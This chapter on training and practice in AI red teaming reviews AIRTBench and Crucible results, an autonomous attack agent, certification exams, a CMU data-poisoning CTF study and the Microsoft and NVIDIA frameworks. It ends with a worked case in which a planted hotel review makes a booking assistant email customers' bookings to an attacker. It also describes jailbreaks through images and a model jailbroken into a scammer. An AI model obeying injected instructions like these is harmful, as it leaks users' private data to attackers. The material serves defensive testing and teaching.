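In 2025 Dreadnode gave the challenges to language models instead of people. For *AIRTBench*, twelve models each received the description and starter notebook that human players get, wrote and ran Python code, and had up to 100 steps to submit the flag. All but one of the models made ten runs at each of the 70 challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 challenges (61.4 per cent) at least once and succeeding in 46.9 per cent of its runs. It could solve some challenges fairly reliably and others not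 at all. If each run had had an independent 46.9 per cent chance of success, ten runs per challenge would have solved almost all 70.

Its results varied greatly between kinds of attack:

| Kind of challenge | Challenges | Successful runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 20 | 62.0% |
| Prompt injection in RAG | 5 | 60.0% |
| Data analysis | 14 | 33.6% |
| Model inversion | 5 | 32.0% |
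| System exploitation | 5 | 26.0% |
| Revealing a hidden prompt | 3 | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is odd because people found one of those challenges fairly manageable. Of the 768 people who tried it, 212 succeeded, but only one of the twelve models did, in one run out of ten.

*AIRTBench* also reports that models were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. On an easier challenge, human players took an average of 41.6 hours and the successful models about a minute. Those human times probably include long breaks, because the Crucible study counts all the time between a user's first submission and the successful one, even if the user went away for a week. It also reports that successful users spent a median of 22 minutes. The models were faster, but 5,000 is not a fair estimate of how much work they would save. Almost all the challenges were public and the models'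 notebooks had internet access, so some solutions may have come from published write-ups.

All twelve models are now well out of date. The best newer evidence comes from conventional hacking challenges, where progress has been fast. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9 per cent of the Cybench challenges given ten trials, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 doubled that rate about six months later. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, describe an event where the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three required an eight-gigabyte file that the organisers had to hand out physically, a game on a physical console, and social engineering of the organisers in person.

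A current model would therefore probably do much better on *AIRTBench* than the 2025 leader. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because attacking a model takes different skills from attacking a web server, and the targets improve too. An instructor can find out whether an agent can solve a particular set of labs by running one on them.

### An agent that runs the whole test

In the system that Dheekonda and colleagues describe, an operator types what to test in ordinary language, and an agent chooses among more than 45 attacks, writes the Python script, runs it, scores the answers and drafts the findings. In their demonstration, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout against 68 objectives concerning harmful content and bias. It ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. The paper gives an attack success rate of about 85 per cent.

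Dheekonda and his co-authors work for Dreadnode, which sells the platform the agent needs, and they tested only one target. The 85 per cent success rate (573 of 674 attacks) also depends on a generous definition of success, which counts any attack scoring at least 0.3 out of 1 as a finding. The paper also lists 401 jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals, so 59.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded fully. These figures are consistent only if the remaining 152 findings, all of low severity, were answers that the same system had classed as refusals.

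Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, and the paper doesn't compare its verdicts with human ones. The target was also fairly easy, since by the paper's own measure 80 per cent of attacks succeeded even without any technique for disguising the request. Results like these don't carry over to other models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker on four leading models, and the estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, its testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

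The claim that such an agent reduces weeks of work to hours is plausible for writing and running attacks, which people find tedious. But Dheekonda and colleagues didn't time a human team on the same task, and they expect a full assessment to take days. The three hours also exclude most of the checking. Reviewing all 573 findings at two minutes each would take about 19 hours.

### Whether human judgement is still essential

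OffSec, Microsoft and NVIDIA all maintain that human judgement is still necessary. OffSec has an obvious interest in saying so because it sells training to human testers. Microsoft and NVIDIA give away tools that automate the work, so their view deserves somewhat more weight. But "judgement" covers several tasks, and the evidence differs for each.

The claim that successful attacks need a person is weakest for the step of making the attempts. Crucible users who relied only on automation had the highest success rate, and the models in *AIRTBench* solved dozens of challenges without help. People are still useful because they can find what software misses, as the people OpenAI hired to attack its retrained GPT-5-Mini did.

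The need to check results is a better argument for human testers. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that judging models can report false successes or exaggerate their severity, and their platform lets a reviewer correct a verdict and recalculates the totals. Their own headline figure, for example, includes refusals as successes, which anyone who read the outcomes beside it would have questioned.

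An agent may not know enough to judge how serious a finding is. Dreadnode's system sets severity from the type of objective and the score, and it always rates a high-scoring leak of a hidden prompt as critical. That rating is right if the prompt contains a database password, but the leak hardly matters if the prompt only instructs the chatbot to be cheerful. A client who receives 200 trivial leaks rated critical will have trouble spotting the one that contains a password.

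In all these studies, people had already chosen the target and the objectives, and on Crucible a flag showed whether an attack had worked. Dheekonda and colleagues let their agent select the attacks but say they have not compared its choices with an expert's. We therefore don't know how well an agent would decide what to test in an unfamiliar company. For now, there is good reason to keep people in charge of checking results and judging severity, though the evidence comes from current scorers and could change as they improve.

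### Teaching when agents can solve the labs

Instructors may not realise how capable AI agents have become at solving exercises. Before a university competition for beginners, Macaulay and colleagues asked the organisers about their policy on AI, and the organisers replied that language models weren't much help. An agent the researchers later built solved twenty of the challenges in under ten minutes. These were conventional hacking challenges, but labs on prompt injection have the same weakness because they also have a clear objective, a text interface and an automatic check.

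A learner who uses an agent to get the flag in a practice lab may learn very little, though nobody else is cheated. One of the three people Macaulay and colleagues interviewed had meant to take up cryptography, then found that the model could do it all and decided he didn't need to learn it. Three interviews are too few to tell how common this is. Relying on the agent is rational for a learner who only wants the points, so instructors who care about the skill also have to reward something other than getting the flag.

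Banning AI would remove a real benefit. Macaulay and colleagues describe an occasional player who got stuck on an unfamiliar restriction. An AI assistant identified the kind of problem and suggested a suitable technique without producing the flag, and the player could continue. But players don't necessarily learn more from a weaker assistant. At an event for younger players, the organisers supplied a model that could explain concepts but not solve challenges. Many teams tried to get it to solve them anyway, failed, and lost interest.

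Obscuring the flaws in the labs is unlikely to help either. Macaulay and colleagues found that hiding a program's source code or placing the flaw in a large application annoyed human players but did little to stop the models, which read code much faster than people do. In labs on attacking AI systems, the equivalent would be a longer hidden prompt or a larger document store.

A better plan is to have learners do each kind of attack once by hand, without AI tools, before automating it. Someone who has worked out which layer of a chatbot blocked a message is more likely to notice when a scorer wrongly counts a filter's error message as a success. The harder labs can then allow any tool, since learners will probably have the same ones at work.

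Instructors can also set exercises in which learners check the output of an automated tool. In one case Macaulay and colleagues describe, an assistant confidently gave the wrong route for a ship, and the player found the mistake only by recalculating the distances from the raw data. They call that check the most instructive part of the challenge. An AI red teaming course could give learners the full log of an automated run with, say, 30 reported successes, some of them false. Learners would earn points for finding the false ones, reproducing the real ones and ranking them by the harm they could do to a particular client. An agent could attempt this too, so the instructor should ask learners to explain a few of their decisions in person.

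## How learners are examined and what studies show they learn

An instructor can ask students to explain their decisions in person, but a company that certifies thousands of people needs an exam it can run and mark the same way for everyone. OffSec, GIAC and EC-Council have each announced such an exam on attacking AI systems. The three exams differ so much that passing one does not mean the same thing as passing another.

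### The OffSec exam

The AI-300 course leads to the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI) exam, which candidates could first take in July 2026. OffSec gives them 24 hours to attack a simulated company under remote supervision, and another 24 hours to hand in a report. The network has ten machines. Six form two chains of three, each starting at a machine that candidates can reach from outside. Both chains lead to the same domain controller, the server that manages accounts and logins on a Windows network. A standalone AI target becomes reachable once a candidate has broken into the internal network through either chain. The last two machines have no deliberate flaw and earn no points, so candidates have to recognise when to stop attacking a machine.

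OffSec publishes the points for each type of target but not how many of the six chain machines are AI targets. The number must be four, because AI targets are worth 15 points each, the others are worth 10, and the six add up to 80.

| Target | Number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI target in a chain | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Conventional target in a chain | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Standalone AI target | 1 | 15 | 15 |
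| Domain controller | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The pass mark is 75 points. The conventional targets and the domain controller are worth only 25 points together, so a candidate must beat at least four of the five AI targets to pass. Completing only one chain, along with the standalone target and the domain controller, would earn at most 65 points. A candidate who can't get past the first machine of one chain will therefore fail, unless there is another way into that chain from inside the network.

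The report template from OffSec (2026) begins with a summary for managers and an overview of the attack path. For each machine, candidates then describe what their scan found, how they broke in and how they gained any further privileges they needed, and they add a screenshot of the flag. They must include every command, script and prompt, so that a competent reader could repeat the attack by copying and pasting. Points depend on the report as well as the flag, and OffSec won't ask for a missing screenshot.

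The copy-and-paste standard works well for a badly configured server but less well for a language model, whose answers vary. The template has a place for the prompts but doesn't require the number of attempts. It also has no heading for the severity of each flaw or for repairs, though assessments normally include both.

Candidates in OffSec's OSAI exam may use any tools and reference material, but may not get help from other people. OffSec strongly encourages them to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam "extremely challenging". In almost all its other exams, OffSec bans chatbots because it considers them similar to help from a third party. Allowing them makes the OSAI exam more realistic, but the score then measures the candidate and the AI together, and some AI agents can already solve practice labs alone. As models improve, candidates may need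 less skill to reach the same 75 points. The OSAI certificate never expires, but OffSec also awards an OSAI+ version that lapses after three years unless the holder completes further training.

The template requires candidates to document their use of AI and suggests adding the whole conversation as an appendix. An examiner could use these records to see whether the candidate or the model found each flaw, but OffSec's published marking rules give no points for this.

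### The GIAC and EC-Council exams

GIAC certifies security professionals, and its AI Penetration Tester exam (GAIPT) goes with the SEC536 course from SANS. GIAC currently sells the exam only with a course and will put it on general sale on 9 February 2027. Candidates will attack systems in virtual machines, but GIAC hasn't announced the exam's length, number of questions or pass mark.

A related exam, the GIAC Offensive AI Analyst, may indicate the format of the GAIPT. It has 56 questions, a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 67 per cent. It was GIAC's first exam for a three-day course, and SEC536 also lasts three days. If the GAIPT were similar, candidates would have just over two minutes per question, which is enough for a simple prompt injection but not for exploring an unfamiliar product.

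GIAC says that certificate holders can find and exploit flaws in AI systems. Its seven exam objectives are more modest, and describe what candidates will "understand" or "be familiar with". SANS matches four of them to the first day of its course, one to the second and two to the third. The course has labs on stealing models and evading computer vision, but neither subject appears in the objectives.

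Candidates for EC-Council's exam, the COASP, answer 65 multiple-choice questions and solve five practical ones. EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) Exam Blueprint* gives the weight of each subject:

| Subject | Weight | Multiple-choice questions | Practical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 11% | 4 | 1 |
| Reconnaissance and prompt injection | 22% | 15 | 1 |
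| Outputs, agents and supply chain | 31% | 24 | 1 |
| Poisoning, extraction and evasion | 20% | 13 | 1 |
| Governance and defence | 16% | 9 | 1 |

These weights fit exactly if a multiple-choice question is worth 1 per cent and a practical question 7 per cent. The practical part would then make up 35 per cent of the mark. Whether candidates can pass without it depends on the pass mark, and EC-Council has published two different ranges. The certification page, *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*, lists a six-hour exam with a pass mark from 60 to 85 per cent, depending on how hard that version is. The course page, *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, gives 70 to 80 per cent. If the pass mark were 60, someone could answer every multiple-choice question correctly, fail all five practical questions and still pass with 65. The same candidate would need to get one practical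 question right if the pass mark were 70, and three if it were 85.

The COASP gives much more weight to the older attacks on classifiers than the other two do. Its preparatory course includes labs using FGSM and PGD on images and PGD on audio. The course also covers safety standards for military systems, aircraft and cars, which few testers of commercial chatbots will need. EC-Council calls the COASP the only credential for offensive AI security work with outcomes the holder can demonstrate, but that claim is hard to reconcile with OffSec's exam.

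### What a pass can show

| | OffSec OSAI | GIAC GAIPT | EC-Council COASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 hours, plus 24 for the report | Not announced | 6 hours |
| Tasks | 8 scored machines | Practical tasks, number not announced | 65 multiple-choice and 5 practical questions |
| What a pass can show | The candidate, with AI tools, can break into an unfamiliar network and document how | The candidate can carry out set tasks from the syllabus | The candidate knows the subject broadly and can probably do some of it |
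| What it leaves open | How much the candidate contributed, and whether they can judge severity | Whether they can decide what to attack | Whether they can carry out most of the attacks they recognise |

In *The Critical Role of Reliability in Cybersecurity Practical Exams* (2024), GIAC argues against exams built around a single scenario, which would include OffSec's, because a penetration tester who breaks into a few machines may just have known those particular flaws. GIAC defines reliability as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which is usually called validity. Reliability means consistency, or whether the same candidate would get a similar score on another version of the exam.

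GIAC is right that more tasks usually make an exam more reliable. If one task has reliability *r*, the standard formula for *k* similar tasks is

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

GIAC claims a reliability above 0.9 for its Applied Knowledge exams, a separate series with 25 tasks each. A figure of 0.9 implies a reliability of about 0.26 for a single task, so eight such tasks would reach only about 0.74. This is at best a rough guide to OffSec's exam, because each of its eight targets can take hours and may reveal more about a candidate than a short task does. But a candidate who gets stuck early in a chain can't attempt the later machines. Only data from real candidates could show which exam is more reliable, and GIAC isn't a neutral source because it competes with OffSec.

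An exam made up of short tasks with obvious topics could produce very reliable scores without testing whether candidates can decide what to try. OffSec's network does test this, because candidates have to work out which machines have an AI flaw.

None of the three companies gives a pass rate on its exam pages, or a study of whether people who pass go on to find more flaws at work. EC-Council says it tries out its questions on a sample group before setting the pass mark, but doesn't give the results. GIAC is accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17024 for how it runs its certifications. This gives some assurance that its procedures are fair, but doesn't establish that the GAIPT measures skill in attacking AI systems.

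ANSI, the US standards institute, warns that pass rates and the difficulty of each question aren't enough to judge an exam. A 30 per cent pass rate, for example, might mean that the exam is demanding or that many candidates were unprepared. A validity study would have to compare exam scores with later performance on systems whose flaws are already known. It is early for such a study because the OSAI is only a few months old and the GAIPT isn't yet on general sale.

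### Two challenges at Carnegie Mellon

Exams also can't show what a course taught, because some candidates could have passed before they enrolled. Kakkad and colleagues, whose survey of professionals supported more security training for machine-learning engineers, also studied learning more directly. They built two capture-the-flag challenges for picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's free educational site, and tried them on 15 students at the university.

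Both challenges are about a spy in a bakery company. In the beginner's challenge, LollyAI, the player types sentences to train a classifier to distinguish six product categories. The classifier retrains after every sentence, and the flag appears once it is at least 80 per cent confident about each of six test sentences. Players can't enter the test sentences or repeat a sentence. LollyAI players train the model properly, although the paper's abstract describes both challenges as demonstrating poisoning. At most, they learn that a user's input can change a model, which they need to know before they can poison one.

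The advanced challenge does involve poisoning. The bakery's website now has a chatbot that learns from its conversations with customers. Players can see the chatbot's training data and must send it misleading messages until it mistakes the bakery's best-selling cookie for another product.

Each student had 15 minutes for each challenge, and the questionnaire took up the rest of the hour. Twelve of the 15 solved LollyAI, and nobody solved the chatbot challenge. With so few students, these results are compatible with a wide range of true success rates. For LollyAI, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 55 to 93 per cent. For the chatbot, we can ask how high the true rate *p* could be if 15 failures in a row still had a 5 per cent chance of happening:

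(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.18

Up to 18 per cent of similar students might therefore have solved it. These ranges allow only for chance, and the students weren't typical beginners. Posters and an online message had invited "security or CTF enthusiasts" to take part for $50. Fourteen of the 15 had already used a CTF site. Ten specialised in information security, and only two listed artificial intelligence as a speciality.

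Eight of the 15 students thought 15 minutes was enough for the chatbot challenge, although none of them had solved it, so a longer session might not have helped much. The jump in difficulty seems a more likely problem, because students went straight from training a classifier to an attack where they had to work out which messages would shift the classifier the way they wanted. Kakkad and colleagues propose a middle level with simple poisoning and label flipping, along with hints and links to articles. Checkpoints would also help.

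The students rated the same four statements before and after the challenges. Their interest in machine learning didn't change. They became slightly less convinced that CTFs are good for learning about security, but more convinced that CTFs are good for learning about subjects such as machine learning. More of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. The study had no comparison group, and students who have just spent an hour on a researcher's challenges may give encouraging answers.

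The study didn't test the students' skill separately before or after the challenges. Twelve students solved LollyAI, but they might have been able to solve a similar task the day before. In the questionnaire, students also answered whether the challenges had improved their knowledge of security and of attacks on machine learning, but the paper doesn't report their answers. It concludes that CTFs "effectively" engage interest in the subject. That claim is reasonable for students who were already enthusiasts, but it isn't evidence that they learned how to carry out attacks.

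### The survey of professionals

In the other study, seven of the 12 professionals said they kept up with threats to machine learning, and only those seven were asked to say how, in one sentence. They named online courses, blogs, research papers and, above all, social media, but none mentioned CTFs. Kakkad and colleagues treat this as a sign that professionals don't use CTFs to learn about the subject. But the one-sentence answers may have left out some sources. Even if they were complete, none out of seven is compatible with up to about 35 per cent of professionals who keep up with these threats using CTFs to do so.

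The survey's main finding, that people with a background in security are more concerned about these attacks, has a more serious problem. The paper measures concern with question 13, which in the appendix asks whether people agree that "Machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem" and has nothing to do with attacks. The answers in the paper's tables run from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant", which are the options for question 10, on how relevant security is to machine learning. The tables are probably mislabelled, but question 10 doesn't measure concern very well either, because someone could consider security highly relevant and still think that current protection is adequate.

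The significance tests are also wrong. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples. It takes the probability of the observed table of answers, assuming no association, and adds the probabilities of all other possible tables that are no more likely. The paper stops after the first of these steps, and three of the four results below also contain arithmetic errors. Recalculating them from the paper's own tables gives very different values:

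| What the paper compares | Published value | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' experience in security, and how relevant they consider it | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Professionals' education in security, and how relevant they consider it | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Professionals' education in privacy, and how relevant they consider security | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Students' field of study, and whether they prefer CTFs for learning | 0.006 | 0.07 |

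None of these p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, even before correcting for multiple tests. Among the professionals, the only result close to that threshold is also in the opposite direction to the one expected. Only one of the seven people with an education in security called it extremely relevant to machine learning, compared with three of the five without one.

Machine-learning engineers may well need more security training, and several of the professionals recommended it. Five of the 12 had come across security flaws in their own machine-learning projects. But the survey doesn't show that engineers without a security background care less about these attacks.

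### Other evidence on learning

Most of the earlier research on learning through challenges that Kakkad and colleagues cite is about conventional security. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili built a whole curriculum from hacking challenges, and most of their students said they had learned something new, though they found the work arduous. Dabrowski and colleagues, and Leune and Petrilli, report that competitive games taught security effectively and made students more interested in it. Grover and colleagues combined AI and cybersecurity in a high-school course, and teachers responded positively overall.

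These results make it plausible that people can learn to attack AI systems in the same way, but students' own reports of learning are a weak substitute for a test. Learners who attack a chatbot may also draw the wrong lesson from a lucky answer, which is less of a risk in conventional security. Records from practice sites such as Crucible can't establish how much people learned, because they show who solved a challenge but not what those people could do beforehand.

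### A better experiment

A course is useful to an employer if it helps people test a system they haven't seen before. To find out whether it does, researchers could recruit 80 penetration testers who had applied for the course and randomly assign half to take it straight away. The other half would spend the same number of hours on free labs and documentation, then take the course after the study. The hours need to match because any difference between the groups might otherwise come from extra practice rather than the teaching.

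Everyone would take a test before the course, just after it and six months later. In each test, they would have four hours to examine a different product, such as a travel company's booking agent, with no hints about what was wrong with it. The researchers would plant 12 flaws in each product and have outside experts confirm that all of them could be exploited. They would also vary the order in which people saw the products, so that an easy product in the last test wouldn't be mistaken for progress.

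Six of the flaws would be kinds the course had taught, but in a new setting. For example, if the labs had used a poisoned supplier guide, the booking agent might read a poisoned hotel review. The other six would be in components the course didn't cover. If the course group improved only on the familiar kinds, it would have learned some useful techniques. If it also found more of the unfamiliar flaws, it would have become better at investigating AI systems in general, which would be more valuable because products change quickly.

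Graders who didn't know which group each person belonged to would try several times to reproduce every reported flaw, and would count false findings as well as real ones. Suppose the course group found six real flaws on average and the other group four, but the course group also reported five that didn't exist. A client might then spend more time checking the false ones than the two extra real findings were worth.

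The researchers would give all the testers the same AI tools, keep the logs, and also run an AI agent alone on each product. If the agent found as many flaws as the graduates using it, the researchers would learn little about the graduates' own skill. A short additional test without AI could help separate that skill from the AI's contribution.

The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. If *d* is that improvement, measured in standard deviations of the test scores, an experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it needs about

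*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people in each group. For an improvement of half a standard deviation, *n* is 63. Fifteen people in each group would be enough only for an improvement of about one standard deviation, which is very large for a short course. The researchers could manage with fewer people by using the first test to allow for differences in skill that existed before the course. If its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, the requirement falls by about half, to 32 in each group. Forty would leave room for one in five to drop out. People who gave up the course but still took the tests would count as part of the course group, since otherwise the results would favour a course that drove away its weakest students.

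Most of the work would be grading. Checking ten reported flaws in each of 240 tests, at ten minutes per flaw, would take 400 hours. A course provider could avoid much of this by putting a flag behind each planted flaw, so that graders would only have to check findings submitted without a flag.

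## How the skills are used to assess deployed systems

Learners in a lab know there is a flaw to find, but a tester hired to assess a company's product has to decide what to attack, get permission, and explain to the owner why each finding matters. NVIDIA gave its 2023 class a basic method for such assessments, based on the framework its own red team uses.

### NVIDIA's assessment framework

The top of the framework holds the risks that a company's managers already track as governance, risk and compliance. NVIDIA lists three: a technical risk that someone compromises a system through a flaw in it, a reputational risk that a model's behaviour reflects badly on the company, and a compliance risk that the system breaks a rule and the company pays a fine. One incident can involve all three. For example, if a badly configured server leaks patient records, the hospital may be embarrassed and have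 to notify the patients.

The bottom layer of the framework lists eight stages in a model's life: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end of life. The assessment has four phases: reconnaissance, then the search for technical vulnerabilities (ordinary software flaws), model vulnerabilities (evasion, extraction, inversion, membership inference and poisoning), and harm and abuse, which includes biased models.

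Testers match each technique to the component it affects. Some applications, for example, run a language model's answer directly as Python code, so anyone who can inject a prompt may be able to run code on the server. NVIDIA treats this as both a model vulnerability and a technical one. A data scientist who looked only at the model might miss the technical vulnerability, which is easier to fix.

The stages also help a company decide where to put its controls. If researchers need pickle, a file format that can run code when someone opens it, the company can allow it during development, block it everywhere else, and convert finished models to a safer format before deployment. MLflow, a common tool for managing machine-learning projects, has no password protection by default, so the company needs network rules to keep outsiders from reaching it.

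Staff can use the framework without attacking anything. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through an invented incident and work out which stages and systems it affects. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a customer asks about a dataset that contained personal information and was used to train several models. Staff have to find out who is responsible for those models and whether that person would notice a change to them.

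NVIDIA's framework organises an assessment but doesn't prescribe its steps, so a newly trained tester will know where a finding belongs but not which attack to try first. The framework also dates from before most companies used agents. In September 2025 NVIDIA published a separate framework, the AI Kill Chain, for attacks on AI-powered applications.

### Microsoft's scheme

Microsoft's red team describes each finding by its system, actor, tactics and techniques, weakness, and impact. The team takes technique names from ATT&CK and ATLAS where possible, and adds the exact steps to reproduce the attack. The next table applies the scheme to two case studies from Bullwinkel and colleagues.

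| | Video-processing application | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that uses generative AI to process video | A model that turns text into pictures |
| Actor | An attacker | An ordinary user |
| Tactics and techniques | Scan the services behind the application, then send it a malicious video file | Ask for pictures of people at work without stating their gender |
| Weakness | An outdated component that lets a file trigger requests inside the network | Bias in the model |
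| Impact | Access to internal resources | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |

The flaw in the video application was in a component separate from its model, so a tester who tried only jailbreaks would have missed it. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. In the other case nobody was attacking the system, which is why the scheme uses the term "actor" rather than "attacker".

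Weakness and impact have separate headings because one attack may exploit several weaknesses, and one weakness may need several repairs. Microsoft's red team only identifies the risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

Testers begin an assessment by asking what harm the product could do in the place where people will use it, then work backwards to the ways someone could cause that harm. The same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and its mistakes would matter far more in a hospital. The testers also consider what the model can do. A small model that can't read base64, a common way of encoding text, won't follow instructions hidden in it, so testing for that attack would probably waste their time.

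### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It found that basic techniques often worked as well as attacks that compute gradients. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers put the same instructions in a picture.

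Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study by Apruzzese and others of 100 web pages that got past a phishing detector and may have been designed to. Their creators used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a logo. These tricks are still evasion, so a learner who has studied FGSM will understand why they work. But on a real assessment, it is better to try cropping the logo before using FGSM.

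The team often combined techniques. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to find the names of an application's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Someone who had only done single-technique labs would have practised each step without learning how one could lead to the next.

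Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking, because a new capability may create kinds of harm that no benchmark measures yet. To explore what a criminal could do with a persuasive model, the team jailbroke one into acting as a scammer and connected it to software for spoken conversation. A fixed set of prompts might have shown that the model would write a scam, but not that someone could build a working scam system around it with readily available tools.

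Benchmarks also leave out much of the context. In another operation, the testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one. Microsoft is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging such conversations, because a reply that is harmless to most people could be dangerous to someone thinking about self-harm.

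Red teaming and benchmarking overlap in practice. For the image generator, the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in every picture, which is effectively a small benchmark. The paper prints four of the pictures but not the counts, so readers can see that the bias occurs but not how often. Benchmarks are better for comparing models, and failures that red teamers discover can become tests in the next benchmark. Microsoft's own team chose the five case studies, so readers can't tell from them what a typical assessment finds.

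### One finding, from the lab to the report

Suppose a learner has completed a lab on indirect prompt injection by planting a document that made an assistant reveal a flag. A travel company then hires her to assess its booking assistant, which reads hotel reviews, answers customers' questions and can email them a copy of their booking. The company and any figures in this example are invented.

Before testing anything, she and the company agree on the rules of engagement, which Sinha and colleagues describe as setting out the scope, the threat model, the legal position and each side's expectations about disclosure. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the possible scope into the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use. It also recommends listing what is excluded, which tools the testers may use, how they must handle data, and what to do in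 an emergency. Here, she may test a copy of the assistant with invented customers, but not the payment system or the public website.

The travel company can't give permission on behalf of a supplier. If another company hosts the model, the tester also has to check that company's terms. Sinha and colleagues note that the terms of leading providers often don't protect good-faith security research.

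In her threat model, the attacker can post a hotel review and wants other customers' details, perhaps to send them convincing fake invoices. The attacker has black-box access and can't change the assistant's instructions. She also considers an employee who could change them, but decides that employee could probably read the bookings anyway.

The tester plants a hotel review that tells the assistant to send a copy of the booking to her test mailbox, then asks an ordinary question about the hotel. On the third attempt, an invented customer's booking arrives. In a lab, she would have the flag and could move on, but the company needs to know how often this could happen. She makes 40 new attempts with the same review, each in a fresh conversation with a different question. An attempt counts as successful only if the mail log shows that the booking was sent to her address. She leaves out the first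 three attempts because she stopped as soon as one worked, so including them would bias the estimate.

Six of the 40 attempts succeed, an attack success rate of 15 per cent. With *p* = 0.15, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95 per cent interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of about 7 to 29 per cent. A much shorter test might have missed the problem. OWASP's guide uses 15 attempts as an example of a threshold for flagging a prompt, but an attack with a true success rate of 15 per cent would have about a 9 per cent chance of failing all 15.

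OWASP wants every finding to include the test case, the evidence, an impact assessment and specific advice on repairs. The tester saves the review, the questions, the mail log, the model's version and all 40 conversations. She includes the failed attempts because the company will need the whole set to judge whether a repair has worked. Her report also has to give the number of attempts and a severity for each finding, which OffSec's exam does not require.

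OWASP suggests four levels of severity, which each company can adapt:

- critical, for immediate safety or security risks
- high, for significant effects that need a rapid response
- medium, for problems that need a planned repair
- low, for minor issues to track

The severity level depends on the success rate, the number of customers exposed and the information the attack can leak. If 2,000 customers a month asked about a hotel with such a review, a rate of 15 per cent would leak 300 bookings, with an interval from about 140 to 580. Only the company can supply the number of customers, so the tester can't judge the severity alone. She rates the finding as high because each booking contains a name, a phone number and the dates when someone will be away from home. If the assistant could send only a public list of hotel facilities, she would rate the same injection as low, even with the same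 success rate.

### Repair and retest

The company first changes the software to mark reviews as untrusted text and adds a filter that looks for instructions in them. The tester repeats her 40 attempts, and none succeeds. The upper limit on the success rate *p* comes from the same calculation as for the 15 students who all failed the chatbot challenge:

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.07

The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 7 per cent, or roughly 140 bookings a month. The range from before the repair also starts at about 7 per cent, but the repair very probably helped. If it had changed nothing, the chance of all six successes falling in the first 40 of the 80 attempts would be only 1.3 per cent. To lower the upper limit to 1 per cent, she would need about 300 attempts without a success.

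Even 300 failed attempts would be evidence only about this review and this kind of question. An attacker whose review stopped working would write another, and defences that mark or filter untrusted text have often failed against attackers who adapt. The tester should therefore spend part of the retest writing new reviews designed to get past the filter.

The second repair is in the mail tool, which now sends bookings only to the address on the customer's account. She tests it without the model by calling the tool directly with a different address. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends this kind of test and warns that a control written only into the model's instructions isn't enforced against injection. If the tool rejects the address every time, this leak no longer depends on whether the model follows the instructions in the review. She also tries awkward cases, such as entering two addresses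 at once or having the assistant change the address on the account first.

She then checks whether the assistant still works for customers. Some may have used it to send a booking to a travelling companion, and the company may need to restore that feature with a confirmation step. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the exercise is performative unless companies track each issue and verify that the fix hasn't introduced new problems. Microsoft did this through repeated rounds of attack and repair, called break-fix cycles, when it prepared its Phi-3 language models.

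In the final report, the tester can mark the email leak as repaired, but not the underlying injection weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a weakness with no known fix as a class, and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within that class. The planted review is one such vulnerability, and an instruction in a hotel's own description could be another.

### What labs leave out

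Learners in a lab can keep going after 40 failed attempts because they know a solution exists. When an attack on a deployed product fails, the tester has only a limited number of days to work out whether the product is secure or she chose the wrong approach. OffSec's exam comes closest to these conditions, since two of its machines have no deliberate flaw.

A report with no findings is useful only if the reader knows what the tester tried. OWASP advises testers to decide in advance which layers they will cover and how deeply, then list every type of threat they didn't test. It counts these gaps as findings. If the travel company hears only that its assistant passed, it may assume that the test included the payment system.

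Real assessments can also harm people. If the tester had posted her review on the public website, real customers' bookings might have reached her mailbox before she could delete the review. Testing on a copy avoids this, but the copy may have an older model or fewer tools, so the results may not apply to the live product. Testers may also have to read large amounts of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend giving them ways to step back from the work and mental-health support.

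Much of a real system is unknown at the start of an assessment, even to its owner. For example, the marketing department might have a tool that summarises the same reviews the booking assistant reads, and the tester may not have been told about it. A review planted for the assistant would then reach both tools. Lab instructions usually name the target, so learners get little practice in asking who else uses the same data.

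### Is AI red teaming security theatre?

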